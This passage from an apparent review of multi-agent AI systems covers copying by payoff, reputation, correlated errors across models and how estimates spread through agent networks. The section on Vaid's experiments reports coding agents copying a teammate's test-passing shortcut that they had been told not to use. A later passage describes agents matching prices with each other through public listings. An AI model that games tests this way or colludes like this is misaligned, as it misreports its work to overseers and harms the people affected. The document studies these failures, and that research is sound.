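Adding candidates makes it more likely that a useless fix will do well by luck, even though the correct fix is no worse than before. With 99 useless fixes, there is a 45% chance that at least one passes all ten runs. A payoff-biased agent therefore needs much better measurements when it searches a large shared library of methods than when it chooses between two.

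The winner's score is also too high on average, because the agent picked the winner for its high score. Testing the winner again corrects this, since a useless fix that passed all ten runs will pass only about six of the next ten. Developers who keep a model's highest-scoring outputs as training data face the same problem.

Repeating the selection doesn't necessarily help either. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) describe a simple model in which the average skill of the survivors can rise at first and later fall.

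### When nobody can see the scores

Prestige is useful when learners can't observe success directly. *Acculturation and market integration are associated with greater trust*, a study of Maasai herders in Tanzania, gives the common argument that a single performance is a noisy guide to ability, while a person's standing can reflect many performances that others have watched.

In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) tested when people rely on prestige. In groups of up to ten, 269 people took a quiz of 100 two-choice questions. They could answer each question themselves or copy someone who had. During the first 40 questions, people in some groups could see each other's scores, while those in other groups saw only random ID numbers. For the remaining 60 questions, people could look up how often others had copied each person earlier.

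When the early copiers had seen scores, people used these counts if the only alternative was an ID number, but they preferred scores if those were available. There was no strong evidence that people favoured the counts when the early copiers had seen only ID numbers.

That was sensible, because a count of copies is only as informative as what the copiers knew. The three best players in the experiment each scored over 90%, but their groups never saw scores, and others copied them only two, three and five times. Once people start copying whoever has the highest count, the count grows without any new evidence, much as early recommendations did in the experiment with 48 songs.

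The quiz doesn't show that prestige made people more accurate. Average scores were about 70% in the groups that had seen scores and 67% in the others, and the difference was not reliable. People copied on only 9% to 15% of the later questions, so even a good rule could not have helped much.

### Copying something other than the cause

An agent may succeed for reasons that its imitators can't copy or don't notice. A large model might score best because it is more capable, and adopting its notes or settings won't make a small model equally capable. A related problem arose in Mesoudi's simulation of payoff bias, where useless traits spread along with the one that raised the score.

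People who do well at a task also have trouble passing on what makes them good at it. In the studies reported in *Tips From the Top*, 8,693 people played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best performers helped no more than other advice. People believed it had helped more, even though they didn't know how well their advisers had played. The best performers had written more advice, and readers apparently took the amount as a sign of quality. Agents may make a similar mistake if they judge a shared note by how thorough it looks.

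To find out whether a trait caused a success, a developer has to vary the trait and keep everything else fixed, for example by running the same agent with and without a borrowed setting. This requires extra runs, but a developer can't tell from a leaderboard alone whether the setting caused the success.

### When the score rewards the wrong thing

Payoff bias does the most harm when bad work scores higher than good work, because exact scores and accurate copying then spread the bad work faster. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. The agents had to solve programming problems with one faulty visible test that every correct solution failed. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the fault, or pass the test with a shortcut it had been told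 not to use.

Many of the agents could read a record of their teammates' code, which marked each submission as accepted or rejected based on whether it passed the visible tests. The record therefore made honest solutions look like failures and improper shortcuts look like successes. Only 7% of agents working alone took a shortcut. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted shortcut, 94% took one, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work.

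Vaid then varied what agents saw alongside the shortcut. The results below come from several experiments with one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agents saw | Share that took a shortcut |
|---|---|
| A shortcut marked as accepted | 96% |
| An accepted shortcut and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| An accepted shortcut and a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
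| A shortcut with no mark | 64% |
| A shortcut that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| A shortcut with no mark and a teammate's warning | 20% |

The mark had a large effect, as expected if agents prefer to copy what succeeds. But this payoff bias can't explain why a third of agents took a shortcut after the reviewer had approved only one of 172 examples. Vaid suggests that acceptance works as a kind of permission, and that the record gives agents a method they might not have found themselves. Even a rejected example shows how to pass the test. Vaid didn't test whether removing rejected examples from the record would stop the spread.

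Agents sometimes took shortcuts without an example to copy. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 took a shortcut, compared with 4 of 68 agents that had an empty team record and weren't told this.

Shortcuts also spread through larger groups without any marks. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours. One planted agent took a shortcut in every round, while 64 planted agents submitted honest work. The share of agents taking shortcuts rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. Across the networks, 44% of agents with a shortcut-taking neighbour took a shortcut themselves, compared with 2% of those without one.

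The evidence is mixed on whether the habit of taking shortcuts carries over to a new task. When agents moved on to a second problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen an accepted shortcut took one, compared with 32% of those that had not. But in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents took a shortcut on the second problem.

About 80% of the agents in these experiments were instances of GPT-5.6 Luna, and other models behaved differently. After seeing one accepted example, GPT-4.1 agents took a shortcut 86% of the time, up from 9%, while GPT-5.6 Terra agents did so 58% of the time, up from 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never took a shortcut and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Honest agents also had no way to pass, so these rates are weak evidence about tasks where good work scores well.

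Misleading scores can also affect which agents are given work. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found that several models, when assigning tasks based on agents' past results, favoured an agent whose passes were often not genuine over an honest version of the same agent.

### How closely agents follow payoff

Even when the scores are accurate, agents may not use them well. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (He, Kuhlman and Deng, 2026), groups of 16 agents searched a map of 101 by 101 points for 15 rounds. Every point had an exact payoff between 0 and 100. Each agent was an instance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and could see its own results and those of three neighbours.

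He and colleagues counted a choice as copying if it fell within three units of a neighbour's previous choice. By this measure, agents copied 77% of the time, or 86% if their instructions told them to start at a random point. People in an earlier version of the experiment copied 54% of the time. The correlation between individuals' copying rates and their earnings was 0.25 for agents with the standard instructions, 0.42 for agents told to start at a random point, and 0.69 for people.

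Frequent copying did not in itself prevent high payoffs. Two conventional search programs, which estimated the payoff at untried points from the results so far, chose points near their neighbours' 74% to 75% of the time, and their correlations were 0.87 and 0.90. They reached a payoff of at least 99 in 91% to 99% of games, depending on the difficulty of the map, while the agents with standard instructions did so in only 25% to 54%. He et al. conclude that the agents mostly copied positions without much regard to payoff.

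That is plausible, but the measure doesn't distinguish copying from coincidence. Without the instruction to start at random, agents chose the exact centre of the map in 7,677 of 7,680 first moves. Any agent that stayed near the centre in the next round counted as copying. The correlation also compares individuals and doesn't directly show whether an agent copied its best neighbour. *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) reports that agents in a task based on a social learning tournament gained little from observing peers, but not because they copied poor options.

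### Learning which source lies

A learner that never sees anyone's score can still track who is reliable by noticing contradictions. Anthropic tested this by having a listener make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts each reported part of the truth, and one of them lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The listener received no warning that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout.

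As the lies became more frequent, Anthropic's Mythos 5 stayed about 85% accurate, while the company's Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to matching an ideal listener that knew which scout to ignore. Some models can therefore learn whom to distrust without being prompted to, at least when one scout is scripted to lie and the other three are honest.

The more often a scout lies, the sooner it is likely to be caught. If two honest scouts cover the same facts, a scout that lies 20% of the time has an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of contradicting them at least once in ten rounds. A scout that lies 5% of the time has only a 40% chance. The method also needs honest sources that don't share mistakes, because if two scouts repeat the same error, a third that reports the truth will look like the liar.

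Models don't always use a track record when they have one. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions using two peers, one always right and the other always wrong, and included five earlier rounds that showed which was which. They then switched the peers, so that the reliable one gave the wrong answer. When the peers also showed their reasoning, accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points and sometimes rose. It should have fallen much more if the models relied on the record, so they were mostly ignoring it and judging the current answers.

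Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two steps. The model first assessed each peer from the history alone, then saw the new question and the peers' answers. In a test with one reliable peer and three that gave plausible wrong answers, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on 90 general knowledge questions from 88% to 98%. But relying on the history made Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fall by more than 40% when the trusted peer was suddenly wrong.

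### What a reputation would have to measure

A reputation is a track record that others can consult. It preserves accuracy only if it counts claims that later proved true, rather than claims that peers accepted or repeated. Vaid recommends that systems mark code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. Ratings from other agents are a weak substitute because a group that shares a mistake will rate the agents that repeat it highest.

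The record also has to be long enough to outweigh luck. Suppose one agent has been right 5 times out of 5 and another 180 times out of 200. If every level of accuracy was equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after *s* successes in *n* attempts is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). That gives 86% for the first agent and 90% for the second. A leaderboard that ranks agents by raw percentage would put the first agent above the second, even though its estimated accuracy is lower.

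Ability on one task may be weak evidence of ability on another. Brand and colleagues describe a related study in which volunteer groups in Cornwall chose the person with the best quiz score, rather than the one they respected most, to play a bonus quiz round for them. An agent's record should likewise be kept separately for each kind of task and each version of its model and tools, because an update can change its accuracy abruptly. Chu and Huang (2026) add in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* that a partner's success with help is limited evidence of how well it will work alone.

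An agent's reputation should also separate what it found out from what it passed on. If agent B copies everything from agent A, and A is right 90% of the time, B will also have a 90% record. Other agents may then think a claim both support has two reliable sources when it has one. Recording where each claim came from would prevent this and show that copying B doesn't help when A is wrong.

Reputation also discourages people from lying, because a bad one stays with them. Anthropic points out that agents currently have "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. An operator can copy an agent, change its purpose or restart it under a new name. A track record can still help others decide whom to copy, but it has to be tied to something harder to replace than a username, such as the operator and the model version.

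Even a good reputation tends to become less reliable, because agents check a teammate less once they trust it. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) reports that more capable models cut their costly checks on a proven teammate by about 60% to 85%. This saves effort, and some checks are a waste. Chu and Huang found that 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests that seven models paid for in one set of scenarios had no value even before subtracting their cost.

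If nobody checks a trusted source, its record stops reflecting its accuracy. Suppose a source that was always right starts being wrong half the time. If other agents check a random 5% of its claims, they will find the first mistake after 40 claims on average (1/(0.05 × 0.5)). If they have stopped checking, its reputation will stay perfect while its mistakes spread.

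## Similar models making the same mistakes

One agent can usefully check another only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Suppose a coding agent overlooks a security hole, and a second agent reviews the code. If both agents use the same model, the reviewer may overlook the hole for the same reason, so its approval is weak evidence that the code is safe.

Agents have correlated errors when they make mistakes on the same questions more often than they would by chance. Homogenization is a loss of variety in a population's outputs or beliefs. Either can occur without the other, since agents can express the same mistake in many different ways or give correct answers in similar wording.

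Anthropic gives several examples from its own experiments. When 30 instances of one model started work on a game at the same time, 18 named their branch (a separate line of work on the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Similarity did more damage when agents shared a job queue with limited capacity. They flooded it with programs that sent requests thirty times a second, and agents in one run made 2.4 million requests but got only 117 jobs accepted.

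These are anecdotes, without comparable figures for people. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different contexts and presumably won't all be Claude models.

### How many independent agents a group is worth

Suppose *n* agents each estimate a quantity. Their errors all have variance *σ*², and any two errors have correlation *r*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The error of the group's average then has variance

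*σ*²[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*]/*n*.

With *m* independent agents, the variance would be *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent agents:

*m* = *n*/[1 + (*n* − 1)*r*].

For 100 agents whose errors have a correlation of *r* = 0.3, the effective number of independent agents is 100/(1 + 99 × 0.3), or about 3.3. As the group grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so a million such agents are also equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones. The same calculation works for right-or-wrong answers if a mistake counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0.

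| Correlation *r* | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

Condorcet's result, that the majority of a large enough group is almost always right, fails even at modest correlations. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the error that remains with unlimited voters when a shared factor makes some questions hard for all of them. If each agent is right 80% of the time and the correlation *r* is about 0.3, the majority is wrong about 12% of the time, however many agents vote. With three independent agents of the same accuracy, the majority would be wrong only 10% of the time.

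### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the agents are equally variable and every pair is equally correlated. An average *r* can hide a cluster of near-copies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of closely related models may cast many votes but provide about one vote's worth of evidence, and proposes giving each family a single vote.

Agents' errors can look independent when they are measured from the model's average answer instead of the truth. If the true answer is 100 and one model's guesses scatter randomly around 300, averaging more guesses only brings the group closer to 300. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found this pattern in rough numerical estimates. Different agents' guesses were almost uncorrelated when measured from the model's own average on each question. Yet averaging 30 agents reduced the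 error by a median of only 1% to 2%, whereas unbiased guesses would have reduced it by 57% to 85%. Developers should therefore measure errors from the truth, across many questions.

The correlation between each pair of agents doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. If three agents are each wrong half the time, and no two agents' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. If their errors were fully independent, the share would be an eighth.

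Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. That rate, 5.2%, is about 2.5 times what a standard statistical model based on pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 cases the ratio is uncertain, and a mistake in the answer key would look the same as a shared failure. But no vote among these models could have produced the keyed answer on those problems.

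### Alike from the start or alike by copying

Agents can be alike because they share a model, training data or instructions, or because they have copied each other. Hiding each agent's answer until all of them have committed prevents copying, but it doesn't remove mistakes they all learned in training. A shared environment can also make agents act alike. In the market simulation in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), agents from different model families reached their cash limits at similar times and responded in similar ways.

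These sources are hard to tell apart by watching a working system. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) discusses this difficulty on Chirper.ai, a social network of AI agents, where connected agents may have influenced each other or may have been similar to begin with. An experiment can separate the two by running the same agents with and without access to each other's answers. The isolated agents need as many turns as the others, because a model may change its answer just by reconsidering the question.

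*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of three instances of the same model that either debated or reflected alone. After twelve rounds, the three instances that reflected alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10 independent voters, depending on the model, while the three that debated were worth 1.02 to 1.07. Starting out alike thus reduced the group's effective size by about one voter, and communication reduced it by most of another. In the main three-round experiment, debate improved accuracy by about one percentage point in two of the three models, but unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 points more common with debate than with reflection.

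How much of the agents' agreement comes from similarity rather than copying depends on the task. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested groups of up to 30 instances of a small Qwen model. On hard multiple-choice questions, agreement was already 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the agents communicated, so copying could not raise it much. On arithmetic problems without answer options, agreement rose from 0.51 to 0.78 after debate.

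On the arithmetic problems, thirty debaters produced the equivalent of about 1.8 equally common answers. Agents that reviewed only their own answers, or read answers to unrelated problems, produced about six, but much of the extra variety was different wrong numbers. When Bertalanič and Fortuna looked only at whether answers were right or wrong, the effective number of agents levelled off in every condition.

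Controlling for extra turns can change a study's conclusion about the effect of conversation between agents. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had eight instances of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds, then take a short, unrelated personality questionnaire. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted about 0.92 points more than those of instances that had done nothing in between. But instances that spent the same number of calls thinking alone also shifted about 0.70 points more than the idle ones, which is about three quarters of the apparent effect of conversation, and the remaining difference could be chance.

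The experiment measured how far agents moved, not how alike they became. Still, Zheng and colleagues are right to treat each interacting group as a single observation. Eight agents that have talked to each other are not independent, so counting them as eight separate results overstates the evidence.

### How correlated current models are

Models from different companies also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.

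Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers controlled for those similarities. Random choice is a weak baseline for this agreement, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. But shared errors distort a vote just as badly when they come from a tempting option as when they come from a flaw in shared training data.

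In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time. Comparable panels of people were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges.

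The "right" answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed on many of the sentence pairs. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings. That probably doesn't explain all of them, because the correlation was 0.44 on a different test with fixed answers. Chen found similar correlations, 0.38 and 0.46, among 15 newer models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

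A group of models can therefore vote for a wrong answer even when at least one member has the right one. For 98.4% of the questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

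### Similar ideas and similar wording

Homogenization is harder to measure when a question has no right answer. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. Software scored how similar pairs of answers were in meaning, with 1 for identical texts. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity of its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

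Much of that similarity arises because the answers respond to the same request. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) scored the similarity of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so the shared request doesn't explain all of the similarity.

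Newer models still favour one idea. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 metaphors for time from 15 models, and 80.5% of the metaphors compared time to a river. But people have made the same comparison since Heraclitus, and neither study has a usable human baseline.

### Mixing model families

Using models from different companies makes their errors slightly more independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. The average error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% within families to 8.9% across them, and with another way of reading the verdicts it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

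The reason is that this share depends on accuracy as well as correlation. If two models accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, both accept the same one with probability

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. Lowering the correlation between their errors (*r*) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of false claims that both accept from 9.8% to 8.2%. If the more independent partner accepts 25% of false claims, that share is 9.5%, which removes most of the benefit.

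Models from different developers can also make similar errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Gemma model and a Qwen model were more alike than those of two Qwen models of different sizes. The correlation between two models also varies by task. *The Interaction Tax* (2026) reports correlations between models' scores that range from −0.45 on one optimization task to 0.50 on another.

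It therefore makes sense to choose models that behave differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured how much structure the texts of 38 models shared by testing how well a compression program could shrink two models' answers together. Teams of five models that differed most on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable teams. With this measure held fixed, differences in meaning did not predict fewer shared errors, so models whose answers look varied in content may still share errors.

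Developers can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues separately give each model two claims, exactly one of which must be true, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. The test misses cases where both models accept only the false claim.

### Personas and randomness

Assigning roles to instances of one model is cheaper than mixing models, but it often does little to make their errors more independent. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) gave one model the roles of advocate, domain expert and sceptic. The advocate's errors had a correlation of 0.86 with the expert's. The sceptic's errors were more independent of the advocate's, with a correlation that ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across data sets. However, a sceptic may simply reject more claims, which would replace some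 shared mistakes with new ones.

*Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction* (2026) found that the errors of more distinct personas were less correlated, at 0.39 compared with 0.46 for another set, and that these personas gained more from voting. But each was less accurate alone, and the two sets ended up almost equally accurate, at 75.3% and 76.0%.

Assigning roles to agents can even narrow their discussion. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents wrote research proposals. Groups playing experts from different fields produced the equivalent of 4.65 distinct proposals, compared with 8.08 for groups playing early-career researchers, though the experts' proposals scored slightly higher for quality. Because the agents talked to each other, this result combines the effects of roles and copying.

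Raising the temperature, the randomness in a model's choice of words, can produce more varied answers, but if the model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes that answer more likely to win a vote. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It* (2026), one model flagged noticeably different errors in data tables from sample to sample, but the more random samples still missed the errors it had missed at a temperature of zero. When Kohli raised the temperature of the nine judges from 0 to 0.5, their error correlation stayed at 0.39. Rewording the prompt had no effect either, and asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation to 0.46.

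Open-ended writing gives a slightly better result. Schaeffer and colleagues tried several rewordings, including one that told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Measures of textual variety rose sharply, and the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, an increase that could be due to chance.

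These remedies are of little use if they make agents' errors more independent by adding new ones. For example, an agent that sometimes answers at random will make errors that are less correlated with those of its peers, but it will also be wrong more often.

### When similarity is useful

Agents that think alike can coordinate without talking. The habit that led 18 agents to choose the same branch name could also help an agent guess where another saved its notes. The wiki agents found pages this way, by guessing their names. But agents don't always agree on a convention by themselves, even when that is all they need to do. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), the typical group was down to three or fewer conventions within about 200 rounds, but only a minority of groups had settled on one.

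Coordination that benefits the agents can harm others. Anthropic had several agents sell the same product and removed every channel for private messages. The agents still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny, which kept them from competing.

Models that make similar decisions can also reject the same people everywhere. In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview, and about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. But all the firms had the same job description, and some applicants may not have suited it, so some of the shared rejections may have been correct.

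Agreement on a right answer is not a problem. Two agents that are each right 99% of the time will agree on at least 98% of questions, even if their errors are independent. Making them disagree more would require making at least one of them less accurate. For this reason, Kim and colleagues counted agreement on the leaderboards only when both models were wrong.

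## Who sees whose answers: networks and evidence counted twice

Even agents that tend to make different mistakes can all adopt one agent's mistake if they all read its output. In most systems, each agent sees only some of the other agents' outputs. A coordinator may read every worker's report while the workers read only the coordinator's, or each agent may read the notes of two neighbours. Researchers call this pattern of who reads whom the network's topology, and an agent connected to many others a hub.

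### Repeated averaging

The standard model of how estimates spread through a network goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot in 1974. Each agent starts with its own estimate, and in every round it takes a weighted average of the estimates it can see:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = Σ *T*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ(*t*).

Here *x*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s estimate in round *t*, and *T*ᵢⱼ is the weight it gives to agent *j*'s estimate. Each agent's weights add up to 1. If information can travel from every agent to every other, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own estimate, all the estimates converge to the same number.

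That number is a weighted average of the starting estimates. An agent's weight in it is its influence, *s*, which satisfies

*s*ⱼ = Σ *s*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ.

An agent is therefore influential if other influential agents give it a lot of weight. When connections run both ways and agents weight all the estimates they see equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of estimates it averages.

Suppose four agents, a hub and three workers, estimate how many minutes a database migration will take. The right answer is 100. Each worker says 100, but the hub says 140. The hub averages all four estimates, while each worker averages its own estimate with the hub's.

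| Round | Hub's estimate | Each worker's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 140 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 120 |
| 2 | 117.5 | 115 |
| 3 | 115.6 | 116.3 |
| Long run | 116 | 116 |

The hub averages four estimates and each worker two, so the hub's influence is 4/10 and each worker's is 2/10. The group settles on 0.4 × 140 + 0.6 × 100 = 116, while the plain average of the starting estimates is 110. If a worker had made the mistake instead, the group would have settled on 108.

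After one round, the hub's estimate is the plain average of all the evidence. It then moves away from that average because the hub treats the workers' new estimates of 120 as fresh information, even though they already include the hub's original 140.

Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, assumed that the agents' starting estimates are independent and right on average. They showed that the final estimate of such a group then converges to the truth as the group grows if and only if the largest influence of any agent shrinks to zero. If each starting estimate has variance *σ*², the final one has variance *σ*²Σ*s*ᵢ², where *s*ᵢ is agent *i*'s share of the influence. An agent whose share stays fixed as the group grows therefore contributes an error that never averages out.

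In a group of *n* agents arranged like the four above, the hub's influence is *n*/(3*n* − 2), which never falls below a third. A hundred such agents are equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about nine.

A hub can dominate even if every other agent gives it little weight. If every other agent gives 10% of its weight to a coordinator, and the coordinator gives 90% to its own previous estimate, the coordinator has half of the total influence, however large the group is. Golub and Jackson prove more generally that a group cannot become accurate if everyone in it keeps giving some minimum weight, directly or through others, to the same few agents.

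How quickly agents agree is not necessarily related to whether they are right. Agents agree immediately if they all copy the same agent, but also if they all adopt the plain average of their estimates.

The model assumes that every agent starts with some evidence. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) considers groups in which some have none. The weight of each piece of evidence then depends on how much of the network is closer to its source than to any other, and the final estimate may reflect only a fraction of the evidence. Having some uninformed agents is probably more realistic for AI teams, since in many of them one or two agents run the tests and the rest read about them.

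### One report arriving by several routes

The hub in the example counted its own mistake twice. *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) calls this failure to allow for repeated information "persuasion bias" and shows that it gives well-connected people more influence than their accuracy justifies.

Double counting does more damage when agents combine evidence instead of averaging estimates. Suppose agent A runs a test that is right 80% of the time, and the test blames a crash on a database driver. A tells B and C, and both tell D. If the driver had a 50% chance of being at fault beforehand, the test raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. But if D treats the two messages as separate tests, it multiplies the odds to 16 to 1, or 94%. When D reports this to B, B multiplies D's odds by its own and reaches 64 to 1, or 98%. The correct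 figure is still 80%, because only one test was run.

Averaging can't produce this runaway confidence, because an average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged. The agents in the cascade model avoid it too, because they discount copied choices.

The remedy is a provenance record, a list of the original observations behind each claim. B's and C's messages would both cite A's test, so D would merge the two lists and find one observation. If C had also run a test, the merged list would contain two, and 94% would be justified as long as the tests were independent. In the migration example, agents could pass on the original estimates with the name of the agent that made each one. The hub would then have all four estimates after one round, the workers would have them after two, and everyone would stay at 110.

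Provenance records also let a developer find every claim that depends on A's test if the test turns out to be faulty. But a record doesn't show whether the test was right, or whether two separate observations share a flaw, as when two instances of one model misread the same log. Agents also have to keep the record when they summarise, because replacing the list with "several sources confirm this" makes the double counting impossible to undo.

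### Whether language models average

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, tested the averaging model on eight language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. In most of 73,080 trials, a language model was shown a conversation in which it appeared to have already given a probability for a claim. It then read a peer's probability and gave a new one. An averaging agent would move part of the way towards its peer. When the two initial probabilities were at least 30 percentage points apart, the language models moved away from the peer in 5% to 24% of cases, depending on the model.

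The models also tended to drift in one direction, and these drifts added up. After eight rounds, groups of twelve Gemma 3 4B agents gave false claims an average probability of 79%, while groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents gave them 14%. Changing the network moved the final figure by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82. Wording also mattered in simulations based on Qwen2.5 3B, where the average final probability across all claims was 30% with assertive messages and 61% with hedged ones.

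Dhayalkar overstates the case in concluding that a designer's choice of network hardly matters. One of the main tests is whether a measure of connectivity predicts where populations end up, but in the averaging model that measure predicts how fast agents agree, not what they agree on. The experiments also didn't compare mistakes that start at a hub with mistakes that start elsewhere, and the network should matter most in that comparison. They are better evidence that a bias shared by all agents can outweigh the network's effect. Golub and Jackson's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the agents' errors cancel on average.

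### How many connections

More connections are less clearly helpful when agents search for a good solution than when they estimate a number. Lazer and Friedman (2007), in *The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation*, simulated agents that copied a neighbour's solution if it was better and otherwise tried changes of their own. On complex problems, networks that spread information quickly did better at first but worse in the long run, because everyone soon adopted the same fairly good solution. Agents in sparse networks kept more solutions in use, and some of these led to better ones.

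Derex and Boyd found a similar effect in people in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). In fully connected groups, people copied whoever was most successful, and variety fell sharply. Partially connected groups kept more variety, which let them develop complex solutions that the fully connected groups never produced. But Mason and Watts found in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012) that groups of people did better in networks that spread information quickly. Their task was much like the map search that He and colleagues later gave to language models.

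Barkoczi and Galesic (2016) offered a way to reconcile such results in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*. In their simulations, groups did better in poorly connected networks when agents copied the highest scorer, but in well-connected networks when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts. This is probably because copying the highest scorer spreads a single solution very quickly, and having fewer connections slows that spread and preserves variety. Copying the majority spreads new solutions slowly, so extra connections do less harm.

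The copying rule also matters for estimates. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) points out that in large networks, density makes no difference when agents repeatedly average their estimates. It can matter a great deal when naive agents act one after another, because the earliest agents then have too much influence.

Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, varied the number of connections among language models. Groups of seven agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had rated true or false. Each agent gave a verdict *y* (1 for "false", 0 for "true") and a confidence *p*, and a formula combined them with its neighbours' answers:

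*s*ᵢ = [*αp*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + (1 − *α*)Σ*p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ] / [*αp*ᵢ + (1 − *α*)Σ*p*ⱼ].

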